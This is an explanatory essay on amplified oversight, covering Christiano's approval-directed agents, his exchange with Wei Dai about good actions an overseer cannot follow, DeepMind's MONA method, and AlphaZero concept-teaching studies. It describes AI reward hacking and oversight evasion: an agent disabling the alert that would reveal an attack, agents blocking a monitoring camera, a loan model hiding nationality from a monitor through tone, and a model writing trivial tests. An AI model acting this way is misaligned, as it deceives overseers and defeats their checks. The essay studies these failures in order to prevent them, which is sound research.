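# Amplified oversight and actions that are good for reasons the overseer cannot follow

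## Background: supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisor

Amplified oversight is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. People supervise an AI system with the help of other AI systems, usually copies of the one they are training, so that they can judge work they could not judge unaided. Supervision gets harder as the system becomes more capable. A person can supervise a weak system by rewarding whatever looks good, but once the system knows more than the person about what its actions will lead to, the person may mistake a bad action for a good one or an excellent action for a pointless one.

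For example, a grocer might hand the daily ordering over to an AI system. Every evening the system proposes the next day's order, and the grocer reads it, grades it, and sends it to the wholesaler, with changes if needed. The ordering system is the *agent*, the AI system that is being trained and that proposes or takes actions. The grocer is the *overseer*, the person whose evaluations train the agent or determine what it may do. The overseer can also be a person helped by AI, as in amplified oversight. The grade, once converted to a number the training procedure can use, is the *reward*.

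Most evenings this works. The agent orders extra ice cream before a hot weekend, and the grocer sees why and gives the order a high mark. Then one evening it cuts the milk by a third for an ordinary Thursday. She cannot tell from the order alone whether the agent has found a pattern in ten years of till records or made a mistake.

### Imitation, reward and prediction

The simplest way to train such an agent is imitation, a form of supervised learning. A developer collects the grocer's past orders, along with what she knew when she placed them, and adjusts the model's parameters until its orders are close to hers. The data record what she ordered but not which orders were wise, so the developer should expect an agent roughly as good as the grocer, though faster and cheaper. The agent will rarely puzzle her or do much better than she would have, and the method doesn't work for tasks that nobody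 can demonstrate.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a reward for each, and the training procedure shifts its parameters towards the actions that earned more. This requires someone who can recognise a good action, even if they could not demonstrate one. Developers choose this method when nobody can demonstrate the task, when judging an attempt is easier than producing one, or when they want an agent that outperforms its teachers. The agent can also learn things its overseer does not know, because good predictions help it earn reward and training therefore favours parameters that predict the world well. The overseer can look for patterns in the same data, but she may not find everything the agent has learned.

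*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an Atari game comes with a score and a match of StarCraft II has a clear winner, whereas ordering food, answering emails, writing software and running a business come with no reward function. A programmer can write the reward for a board game in one line (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), but the overseer has to supply the reward for the grocery herself.

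Long-term effects make this harder. The grocer can judge the milk order on Thursday night by counting what is left on the shelf, but it takes far longer to judge a plan to stock less profitable goods in order to keep customers for twenty years. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose proposals are central to this subject, gave a larger example: someone who cares only about human happiness may still want an agent to advance basic science, because the science may one day improve the treatment of cancer. No training run can wait forty years to learn whether it did. Christiano saw only one real way round this, which is to base the reward on what the overseer expects to happen. She may let the action run and watch its short-term consequences before she sets the reward, but beyond that point she has to forecast the outcome and judge how good it would be. Christiano accepted that the competence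 of the reward would then in some sense limit the competence of the learner. If an unaided human sets the rewards, the agent will reason about the distant future at a human level.

Forecasts of this kind are also noisy. If an overseer estimates Alice's happiness in a year's time with and without a cup of coffee today, the errors in the two estimates will be far larger than the coffee's effect. Christiano therefore suggested that the overseer compare actions directly instead of scoring each one separately. Let C(a, a′) be the overseer's estimate of how much better action a is than action a′, so that C(a′, a) = −C(a, a′). Two agents each propose an action, and each agent's reward is the overseer's comparison of its proposal with the other's, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. At the equilibrium of this game, neither agent does anything unambiguously worse than another option it could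 think of. This helps an overseer whose judgements are inconsistent. It helps less if she lacks knowledge, because C is still her own comparison, and an action whose merits she cannot see may lose to a mediocre one that she understands.

### The particle accelerator

Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described this dilemma in a 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. In his example, an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that no human can understand. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse because they do not understand it. If they refuse, he said, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things" that their AI could do.

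Refusing one accelerator design may do very little harm, since another will probably serve. But an overseer who always rejects what she cannot follow will reject good proposals along with bad ones in every field where the agent knows more than she does, and those are the fields where she had the most to gain from it. A *forgone action* is a good action that the agent could find but the overseer will not approve because she cannot see why it is good. The grocer loses only some milk this way, but forgone actions could be a large part of what an AI is worth to an organisation that wants it to do physics or defend its computers.

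Signing off carries a different risk. The physicists would learn fairly soon whether the accelerator runs, but not whether the design has some further consequence that the agent could predict and they could not.

### The exchange between Wei Dai and Christiano

The sharpest statement of the dilemma comes from a discussion in the comments under "Thoughts on reward engineering", an essay in Christiano's series on iterated amplification on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The essay was probably posted there on Thursday, 24 January 2019, because the one before it, *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), is dated 23 January on LessWrong and ends with a note that the next would follow on Thursday. The comments came later.

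Most of the essay concerns problems Christiano considered fairly straightforward, such as noisy judgements and rewards that differ in size by orders of magnitude. He put the harder ones in an appendix. One was informed oversight, which requires the overseer to be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. His example was an agent that has to produce original art. The overseer cannot judge a painting's originality without knowing which other works went into it, and if the agent has memorised those works in its parameters, she has no obvious way to identify them.

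Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to these forums, replied that he had never understood the motivation because he did not see why an AI should need to create original art. He asked for a case with higher stakes. Christiano pointed him to a newer essay about an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. Dai read part of it and still did not see the problem. He asked why not simply give a low rating to any proposal whose rationale the overseer cannot understand. In his view, this would limit the agent to the overseer's level only temporarily, because amplification could raise that level later. In amplification, a person splits a question among copies of the current AI and combines their answers, and so becomes a more capable overseer.

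Christiano considered an action X that works well in practice, though it is hard to discover why. He thought it plausible that such regularities matter a great deal to how humans act intelligently. An overseer who insists on understanding why an action works will never take X. If the reasons are complicated, amplification may not bring them within reach until the agent is much more capable, and by then there will be more sophisticated actions Y, whose reasons only a still more sophisticated agent could understand. The grocer may well come to see why Thursday's milk should fall, but by that time the agent will be able to find improvements to her contracts and prices that she cannot yet understand. Christiano put this tentatively, with "it seems" and "might", and offered no proof that the pattern must hold.

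Dai pressed Christiano on what it means to understand an action. Understanding here meant only that the overseer can see that the action is good, even if she cannot say why. Dai asked whether, if X works, she could just observe that and rate it accordingly. Christiano replied that an overseer who accepts "well it worked, didn't it?" is again missing something the agent may know, such as why an action that looked good was not. He gave an example from computer security, in which a man wants protection from attack and rewards his agent whenever it looks as though nobody has attacked him. The agent searches for actions that will convince him of this, and one such action is to disable whatever would have alerted him to an attack.

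Dai and Christiano turned out to have been discussing different overseers. Dai had assumed that Christiano's overseer rates an action highly only if she can herself anticipate the good it will do, as in his earlier proposal for approval-directed agents, but the man in the security example rewarded what he saw afterwards. Christiano agreed that he had run several proposals together. Some of his remarks explained why the cautious overseer would end up with an inferior agent, and others why the obvious fix, judging by results, would be unsafe. Dai accepted this explanation but was still not sure that the cautious overseer had a serious problem, so he asked for an example of what she would lose. The request was reasonable, because Christiano had used only the placeholders X and Y to show how forgone actions could arise, and had not shown how many there would be or how much they would matter.

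### Why the agent has to be competitive

Christiano objected to Dai's suggestion because he wanted a training method to be *competitive* as well as safe. A safe method is competitive if the resulting system is about as capable as one trained by the unsafe alternative, and costs about as much. By that standard, forgoing good actions is a defect even when nobody is harmed, though the suggestion would be hard to fault if the only aim were to avoid harm. If a model trained on historical records could predict that an action will turn out well and the overseer cannot, an agent that answers to her has no reason to use that knowledge on her behalf, whereas a rival's agent that is rewarded for results will use it.

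He set this requirement because of how he expected people to behave under competition. If the AI that works best and the AI that reliably tries to do what people want are different systems, everyone who deploys AI has to trade one against the other, and he expected competition to push them far towards the one that works best. Whoever develops technology faster tends to end up with a larger share of the world's resources, so a careful developer cannot just opt out and go slowly. In the 2018 interview he called competitive pressure, "in some sense", the only reason there is a problem. He then qualified this by saying that people would hurry even without rivals, because they want nicer things next year, and that perhaps a third of the problem would remain. The two solutions he saw were for developers to agree among themselves to hold back, or for researchers to remove the trade-off by making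 the safe system as good as the unsafe one, which is the aim of his technical work.

The same requirement shaped Christiano's choice of training method. When Dai asked why not train the agent by imitation to avoid some of these problems, Christiano answered that he did not see how the result could be competitive unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. An overseer who consults several AI systems before each judgement also uses a lot of resources. If one judgement takes ten times the resources of one action by the agent, she has to judge fewer than one action in ten, or the judging will use more resources than the agent does. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works.

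AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that he cares more about keeping aligned AIs competitive with unaligned ones than do researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organisation. In comments on a later summary of his research programme, Christiano allowed that aligned systems might still help people in important ways even if they were not competitive. The strength of the objection to Dai's advice, which is to refuse whatever one does not understand, therefore depends on how much pressure a developer is under to keep up with rivals. A developer with no close rivals, or one bound by an agreement that also binds its rivals, could follow the advice and accept a less capable agent.

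An overseer who cannot follow a design has three options. She can refuse it and forgo whatever good it would have done. She can let the agent act and reward results that appear good, at the risk that the agent has learned to produce only the appearance. Or she can use copies of the agent she has already trained to help her understand the design well enough to judge for herself whether it is good. Iterated amplification is Christiano's attempt at the third option. In the interview, he said the hope is for the overseer to always be smarter than the AI she is training.

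## Approving only actions whose merits the overseer can foresee

Some years before Dai gave his advice, Christiano had proposed something similar. In a 2014 essay, now available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, he described an *approval-directed agent*, which takes the action it expects its overseer to rate highest. Dai had this essay in mind when he assumed that the overseer rewards only what she can anticipate.

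### Arthur and Hugh

The essay describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates the rating R(a) that Hugh would give each available action a if he considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)], where the expectation covers Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say. Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur acts on a prediction of his rating.

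Under this definition, no other procedure would choose actions that Hugh rates more highly, but the chosen actions are not necessarily the best. In chess, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would judge best, even if Arthur has found a stronger one that Hugh would take for a blunder. In Christiano's summary, the lesser of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities limits the quality of the decisions. Excellent actions go untaken either because Arthur is the weaker of the two and doesn't find them, or because Hugh is the weaker and Arthur passes over the ones he finds. Those that Arthur finds and passes over are forgone actions.

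Hugh only has to rate actions, and he may be far better at rating an action, given every advantage, than at choosing one on the spot. Because the rating is hypothetical, he can spend hours on a decision that Arthur has to make in a second, with help from powerful computers and a staff of assistants. He can also rate much smaller steps, such as a chess program's choices about which lines to explore, and let the final move follow from them. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and each reflects long thought by Hugh, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh and may make decisions too subtle for him to understand. Christiano counted this as an advantage. He also listed hindsight among Hugh's resources, which fits badly with Dai's reading, because if Hugh rates with hindsight, he is judging results.

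Christiano thought an agent of this kind would fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and would give each proposal only a superficial look, Arthur does careless work, and Hugh soon notices unless he has approved of actions that conceal the mistake. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous, because it has a reason to hide the error from its users. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence goes unused. Christiano called this a serious problem but thought people could fix it by trial and error.

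In a companion essay, Arbital's *Act based agents*, he grouped approval-directed agents with other designs that serve the user's short-term preferences. He said their common drawback is that they have only as much foresight as the user. In some sense, he added, this is also why they are robust, because the agent does not take an action if people cannot see how it helps them. He hoped users could manage this, since a user only has to come close to matching the AI. It would be fine, for example, if she needed a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in a few seconds.

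### How the ratings should treat uncertainty

Arthur's behaviour depends on the scale Hugh uses to rate actions. The obvious scale, which gives 1 to the best available action and 0 to every other, can lead Arthur to take bad risks. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows for certain whether that will happen. Driving across is the best action unless the bridge will collapse, so its expected rating is 0.99, against 0.01 for staying off, and Arthur drives. It accepts a 1% chance of disaster, perhaps to avoid a short detour, because the ratings depend only on which action is best and not on how bad a mistake would be.

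Christiano suggested two repairs and thought Hugh should probably make both. First, Hugh could rate the action by what Arthur knew. He would give crossing a high rating only if Arthur drives across and knows that the bridge is safe, so the action that was best given the information available beforehand gets the 1. Second, Hugh could make the ratings reflect the stakes. Suppose a safe crossing earns 1, a collapse earns 0, and the detour earns d whether or not the bridge is safe. Driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour whenever d is above 0.99. If Hugh would much rather lose ten minutes than a car, he could set d at 0.9999. The first repair is more work for Hugh, because he has to find out what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it had considered.

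In this example Hugh knows more than Arthur. Suppose instead that Arthur has analysed the girders and knows that the bridge is sound, while Hugh could not follow the analysis and would put the risk at 1%. Arthur correctly predicts that Hugh would rate the detour higher, so he takes it. Neither repair would get Arthur to cross, because both deal with his uncertainty and he has none. The outcome is worse if the bridge is about to fail and only Arthur can tell. An agent that strictly follows the definition will then drive across, unless Hugh would rate some other action higher, such as warning him. Christiano noted that when Arthur knows exactly what Hugh will say, approval-direction amounts to doing what Hugh instructs.

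### What it means to understand an action

The grocer from the previous section might understand the cut in her milk order in three senses. She might be able to *state the reason*, for instance that the school across the road is closed that Thursday. She might *see that the cut is good* from the order and the till records, as an experienced buyer can, without being able to say what convinced her. Or she might know only that *similar actions have worked*, because the agent's last twenty strange-looking orders all turned out well.

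Dai meant only seeing that the action is good, whereas Christiano's argument about action X was more about stating the reason. Christiano later said that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work. The two therefore disagreed partly about the meaning of a word. Dai's policy lets an overseer approve an action she recognises as good but cannot explain, so Christiano's worry about forgoing good actions applies only to those whose merits she cannot see even after she has looked.

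Near the end of the exchange, Christiano noted that an overseer sometimes expects an action to turn out well because similar actions have done so before. He thought a competitive agent could not do without such reasoning. But past success means results that looked good at the time. An overseer who relies on it lets observed outcomes influence a rating she gives in advance, and Christiano accepted that the dangers of outcome-based reward can then appear even in an approval-directed agent with no hindsight. Dai objected that people run the same risk without any AI. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try several defences and increasingly use one that seems to work only because it happens to fool the detector. He also asked how this fitted with Christiano's claim that people understand why their own decisions work. It doesn't fit well, because Christiano had already made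 an exception for people who find a great action by luck or by a very powerful search, and that exception probably covers a good deal of ordinary life. An AI makes the problem worse mainly because it can try far more defences.

Christiano also doubted that anyone could apply the rule "only accept actions that we understand". It assumes that the overseer understands all the consequences of some actions and not of others, but in practice any action has many consequences she understands and many she does not. A smaller milk order changes what is on the shelf on Thursday, which she can picture, but it also affects the wholesaler's view of her shop and the plans of a customer who finds no milk, which she mostly cannot. The usual order has effects she cannot trace either, so if she applies the rule strictly, she can approve nothing. Applying it loosely requires a limit on how much ignorance is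 acceptable, which the rule does not include. Christiano also asked how she is supposed to penalise an action that is bad for reasons she does not understand.

Dai suggested replacing the rule by having the overseer ask herself how highly she would rate the action if she had thought of it on her own. This question has an answer for every action. She will sometimes approve an action with bad consequences she did not foresee, but Dai pointed out that she would also do that if she made all the decisions herself. Christiano disagreed because someone who makes a sophisticated decision herself knows why it works.

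The milk order shows what he meant. If the grocer had thought of the cut herself, she would have had a reason for it. To answer Dai's question, she has to imagine having had the idea, but she still does not know the reason. She can imagine making the cut on a whim, and then she will mark it down and lose the saving. Or she can assume that there must have been a good reason, but then she is just trusting the agent.

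The agent's proposals also differ from her own ideas because the agent has searched for ones she will rate highly. Suppose all the possible orders are equally good and her ratings contain normally distributed random errors. If the agent picks the order she would rate highest out of ten, she overrates it by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. If it picks from a thousand, she overrates it by about 3.2. This happens even without any intent to deceive. Dai raised the more worrying possibility that the process proposing the actions might deliberately choose ones whose bad consequences she cannot foresee. Christiano's general answer to errors of this sort is that the overseer should be smarter than whatever generates the proposals.

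The overseer only has to forecast how good an action will be, all things considered, without sorting actions into those she understands and those she does not. She gives an odd action with no visible purpose a lower estimate than one whose use she can see.

### MONA

Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained agents on forecasts of this kind. Their paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, cites Christiano's agents as a similar idea, which the researchers set out to formalise and test. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". This approval, called foresight approval, is the overseer's rating of an action by the good she expects it to do.

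The method aims to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. The team was most concerned about hacks that take several steps, where an early action prepares the ground and a later one collects the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training procedure adjusts the agent so that its action aᵢ in state sᵢ maximises the expected value of

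r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

up to the end of the task, where r is the reward for a step and γ is a number no greater than 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA replaces this sum with

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. An ordinary agent can learn to make a strange first move that pays off nine steps later, because training credits the first move with the later reward. A MONA agent gets credit for the first move only if the overseer thinks it will be useful. She may ask the agent to explain itself or commission weeks of research before she decides, but she may not base rᴬ on what actually happens after the action.

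The team also proved that, at a given step, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state, its immediate reward and its approval, but not later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control them all. The MONA agent still has a reason to make its current action look better than it is, so MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the blog post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the actions people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight at night. Amplified oversight tries to widen that area, while MONA gives the agent no incentive to leave it.

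### What the experiments found

The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same feedback, so the only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated rater scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the code earned reward by passing those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests and trivial code to pass them. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on held-out, high-quality tests.

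The second environment was a loan office. The model had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the team's generated data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored close to 100% without triggering the monitor. When the team changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance fell sharply, which showed that nationality was reaching the second step in some hidden form. In one example, the model described the same finances in more doubtful terms for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about 70%, the best possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

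The third, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole monitored by a camera. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. Agents with a long planning horizon learned to do this, but a MONA agent with a one-step horizon did not.

The results are clear, but two of them depend on details that might not carry over to other tasks. On his podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's lead researchers, why a MONA agent would avoid trivial tests if the rater scored only correctness. Lindner said the rater probably also gave slightly higher scores to thorough tests, and that this was probably the main reason. The team had not tried a rater that scored correctness alone. He defended the rater they used as a fair model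 of a human judge, who may not detect the hack but will find trivial tests a bit odd. On the loan task, he guessed that stronger training might still teach the agent, at the second step, to pick up accidental traces of nationality in the summary.

The team also tested poor foresight by computing a perfect approval function in Camera Dropbox, from an agent that does the task properly, and then adding random noise to it. With more noise, the one-step agent did the intended task less reliably. Even with a lot of noise, though, there was some longer horizon at which the agent did well and did not hack.

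The noise experiment gives some reassurance about careless overseers but little about overseers who do not know enough, because random noise is a better model of inattention than of a lack of understanding. In the comments on the blog post, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, described an agent booking a restaurant table whose overseer approves a click on "Menu" because she isn't paying attention. At the next step she can see the mistake and approve going back, and she is unlikely to approve the same click again right away. The agent wastes some clicks but still books the table. Shah would also let her see the immediate result of each click. More time or a second rater also helps with such lapses. Neither may help the grocer with the milk order, because she has already looked at it carefully, and a colleague with the same knowledge would make the same error.

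### How much the approval may depend on outcomes

MONA leaves open how the overseer should arrive at her forecast. Farquhar and colleagues ranked six ways of doing it, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help her if she had to finish the task herself.
2. She predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without watching what it does. The main experiments used approval of this kind.
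3. She delegates the prediction to someone better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. She finishes the task herself in a simulator and rates the action by the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in the simulator and she rates the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world and she rates the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

The first is very restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the plan herself. The second lets her approve plans she could not have produced, and the team expected it to be the right choice in many cases. To test options further down the list, they tried a version of the loan task in which the approval for a summary came from a frozen copy of the model that read the summary and made a decision. The agent again learned to hack the task, this time by conveying nationality through the tone of the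 summary, and the frozen copy responded to it.

Filan's main objection, which he took from a 2020 post by Richard Ngo, concerned overseers who can predict that a plan will succeed but not how. For example, an AI might set up an unusual corporate structure, and the overseer might correctly foresee large profits but miss the shady dealing that will produce them. She would have seen no reason to give the structure special credit if she had foreseen neither, and would have disapproved if she had foreseen both. Because she foresees only the profits, she rewards the first step of the hack in advance. Understanding in Dai's sense allows this error, because an overseer who believes she can see that an action is good, without knowing why, may be seeing only that it will appear to succeed. Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought it unlikely when people think a plan through themselves. He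 found it more plausible with a prediction market, where some traders might spot the hack and bet on the high reward. He called the choice of approval signal the key problem and said the team had no general answer to it.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA keeps agents from learning excellent strategies that nobody understands, as well as harmful ones. Their example of an excellent strategy is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players, and a human overseer could not have foreseen how strong it was. Almost by definition, MONA agents earn less of the measured reward than ordinary agents do. The team proposed MONA for future systems that are far more capable than people, and did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose hacks people could still detect and correct.

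They still expect that MONA agents can surpass human performance, because people can often recognise a good plan they would not have thought of. Lindner gave the example of reading a student's research proposal and finding it a great idea that would never have occurred to him. To measure how far this goes, Filan suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal and seeing how much better than the amateur it becomes. The paper's three environments cannot answer this, because their designers made sure that the strategies MONA gives up were bad ones. The drop from nearly 100% to 70% on the loan task comes from obeying the rule on nationality. The experiments included no proposals for good actions that the overseer could not understand, so they do not measure how much is lost by forgoing such actions.

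The core team has since moved on to other work. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied how to construct the approval. He repackaged the public code and confirmed from the team's released data that an ordinary neural-network agent blocks the camera in 91.5% of cases and a MONA agent never does. He then replaced the perfect approval function with one learned from examples. His best run produced no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

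Those last two figures are hard to compare. Heath's best run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original runs lasted about a million, so his agent may have had too little training, as Heath suggests. An agent that rarely finishes anything also has few chances to cheat. His learned approval came from two classifiers, one that recognised intended behaviour and one that recognised hacking. MONA was attractive because it should work even when the overseer cannot recognise hacking, and an approval signal that includes a hacking detector does not test that.

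### A plan in concepts the supervisor lacks

In the earlier examples, the overseer at least knew what the proposal was about. The grocer knows what milk is, and Lee Sedol could see where the stone had gone. In March 2026, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes described a case where the overseer doesn't know even that much, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's training scheme). An AI that is supposed to invent futuristic nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. The phrase means nothing to the overseer, so she has no basis for rating the plan high or low.

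Byrnes reached this case through a comparison borrowed from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An agent that maximises the output of a utility function will rewrite the function to give a higher number. The remedy is to judge every plan by the current function, which gives a low score to the plan to rewrite it. Similarly, an agent that maximises a human's evaluation will deceive or manipulate her, and the remedy is to have her judge each plan before the agent carries it out. She does not want to be brainwashed, so she will give a low score to a plan that involves brainwashing her.

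This remedy has two difficulties. First, no person could inspect the billions or trillions of plans an AI would consider, all expressed in terms of its own inscrutable model of the world. A learned imitation of the supervisor has to judge them instead, and it may differ from her. Second, as in the plasma resonances example, the supervisor's present knowledge limits what the AI can think of doing, because the imitation judges plans inside the AI's thinking. In an outcome-based scheme, by contrast, the supervisor is outside that process and can look at the finished nanotechnology.

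Byrnes thinks Christiano's training scheme would not work well enough to solve either problem, but he wants to keep the idea of approval-direction and sees human pride as a working example of it. A man who admires an honest friend may refuse to trick the friend into thinking him honest, even if he is sure he would not be caught, because the friend he imagines while planning the trick is appalled by it. The imagined friend does not have to understand the man's work to have this effect. Byrnes pointed out in the comments that a string theorist might try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom could judge string theory.

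An imagined judge of this kind may therefore rule out deceiving people but be unable to tell whether a plan in physics is any good, which would leave the capability problem unsolved. Byrnes did not claim to have solved it, and when asked what the analogy implies for building safe AI, he wrote that he did not know. In the comments, Dai suspected that human approval has the same limitation, and that this may be why exceptionally able people so often choose mathematics, where others can check their results, over philosophy and long-term strategy, where others cannot. He also asked what would correct an imagined judge whose approval had drifted from what is actually good, since he could see no feedback that would do it.

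## What refusing costs, and what accepting on results risks

Dai had asked for an example of what an overseer loses by approving only what she can foresee. Christiano's case for taking the loss seriously rests on five premises:

1. Some actions reliably turn out well.
2. For some of these, finding out why they work is much harder than finding out that they work.
3. Training lets an agent discover them.
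4. An overseer who needs to know the reason rejects them.
5. A developer whose overseer has no such rule gains from them.

If all five hold, the cautious developer ends up with a less useful agent than its rivals have. Christiano also claims that a stronger agent keeps finding new actions of this kind as the overseer improves, but that claim needs a separate argument.

Medicine supports the first two premises. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, though patients could tell within an hour that it did. But people discovered aspirin without an AI, so chess is a better test of the whole argument. Chess programs find excellent moves without human help, anyone can check who won, and the human judges are very good.

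### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. An overseer could therefore recognise much of what such an agent discovers, and the argument that refusing loses good actions applies to the rest.

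Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the rest. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which is a list of numbers v with one entry for each unit in a layer. When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible continuations and settles on one. The team compared the network's activity along the chosen line, z⁺, with its activity along inferior lines from the same search, z⁻. They then looked for the v with the smallest total size (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) that satisfied

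v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. A v that meets this condition is a candidate for whatever made the program prefer its line. Keeping the total small makes most entries zero, which strips out irrelevant information.

The team filtered the candidate concepts twice. First they checked whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they checked whether each remaining concept was new to people, by testing whether the team could reconstruct its vector, v, better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

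*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, names the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they chose a move in each position. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no labels or verbal explanations. In the third, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

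All four improved. One went from 0 to 5 correct out of 12, one from 4 to 7, one from 3 to 5, and the last from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

A careful judge would turn down some of AlphaZero's good moves. In one position, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would press on by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero moves the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. In another position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then withdraws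 it to the grandmaster's square. The detour looks pointless, but the pawn's advance exposes the black king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and stand better. Without that advance, the same line would leave White in a losing position.

After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever. He or she had missed the idea in all four of the first puzzles on that concept, but then found the right move in two of the four new ones. So an expert may reject a good move at first and approve moves like it after a few worked examples. Without needing anyone to state the reason, the grandmasters learned to see that a move was good, which is all that Dai meant by understanding.

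The evidence for this is thin. The study had only four players and no comparison group who practised on other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may just have primed the players to look for odd moves, though they think players of this strength look for such moves anyway. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, that error looks too small, because thirteen whole-number changes with that average (eight up, three unchanged and two down) have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors. Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero could also hide some learning, since Schut and colleagues noticed that in the last phase players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

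The filtering also limits what we can learn from the result about unteachable knowledge, because the team had already discarded every concept that a weaker network could not learn from examples. The grandmasters therefore saw only concepts likely to be teachable. Many of the rejected candidates were familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so the 97.6% is not an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. The players still failed to grasp some concepts that passed the filters. In one puzzle, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn move for a sensible reason, which was that Black could answer with a rook move that kept an extra pawn. The grandmaster was wrong by AlphaZero's evaluation, which rated the rook as badly placed on that square.

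In some chess positions, there may be no teachable reason why the best move is best. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to compute the result of every position with six pieces or fewer, and stored the results in databases called tablebases. A tablebase gives the best move and the number of moves to the end of the game. In some of the longest wins, strong players see no plan behind most of the moves. A move is right because every reply leads to a position that the program has already marked as won, and nobody has a shorter explanation. A player can still trust the move because she understands how the program calculated it and knows that it calculated the right thing.

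### Whether a rival would gain

Chess supports the first two premises well, and AlphaZero is a clear case of the third, since nobody showed it the moves. The same experiments suggest that once an agent has such knowledge, passing it on can take little training. After 50 rounds of training on a small set of examples, the weaker network reached a level on the concept that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

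But AlphaZero made its discoveries because the result of every game fed back into its training. An agent trained with MONA gets no feedback from later results. Even if it learned from historical records that a strange action works, it would have no incentive to propose the action.

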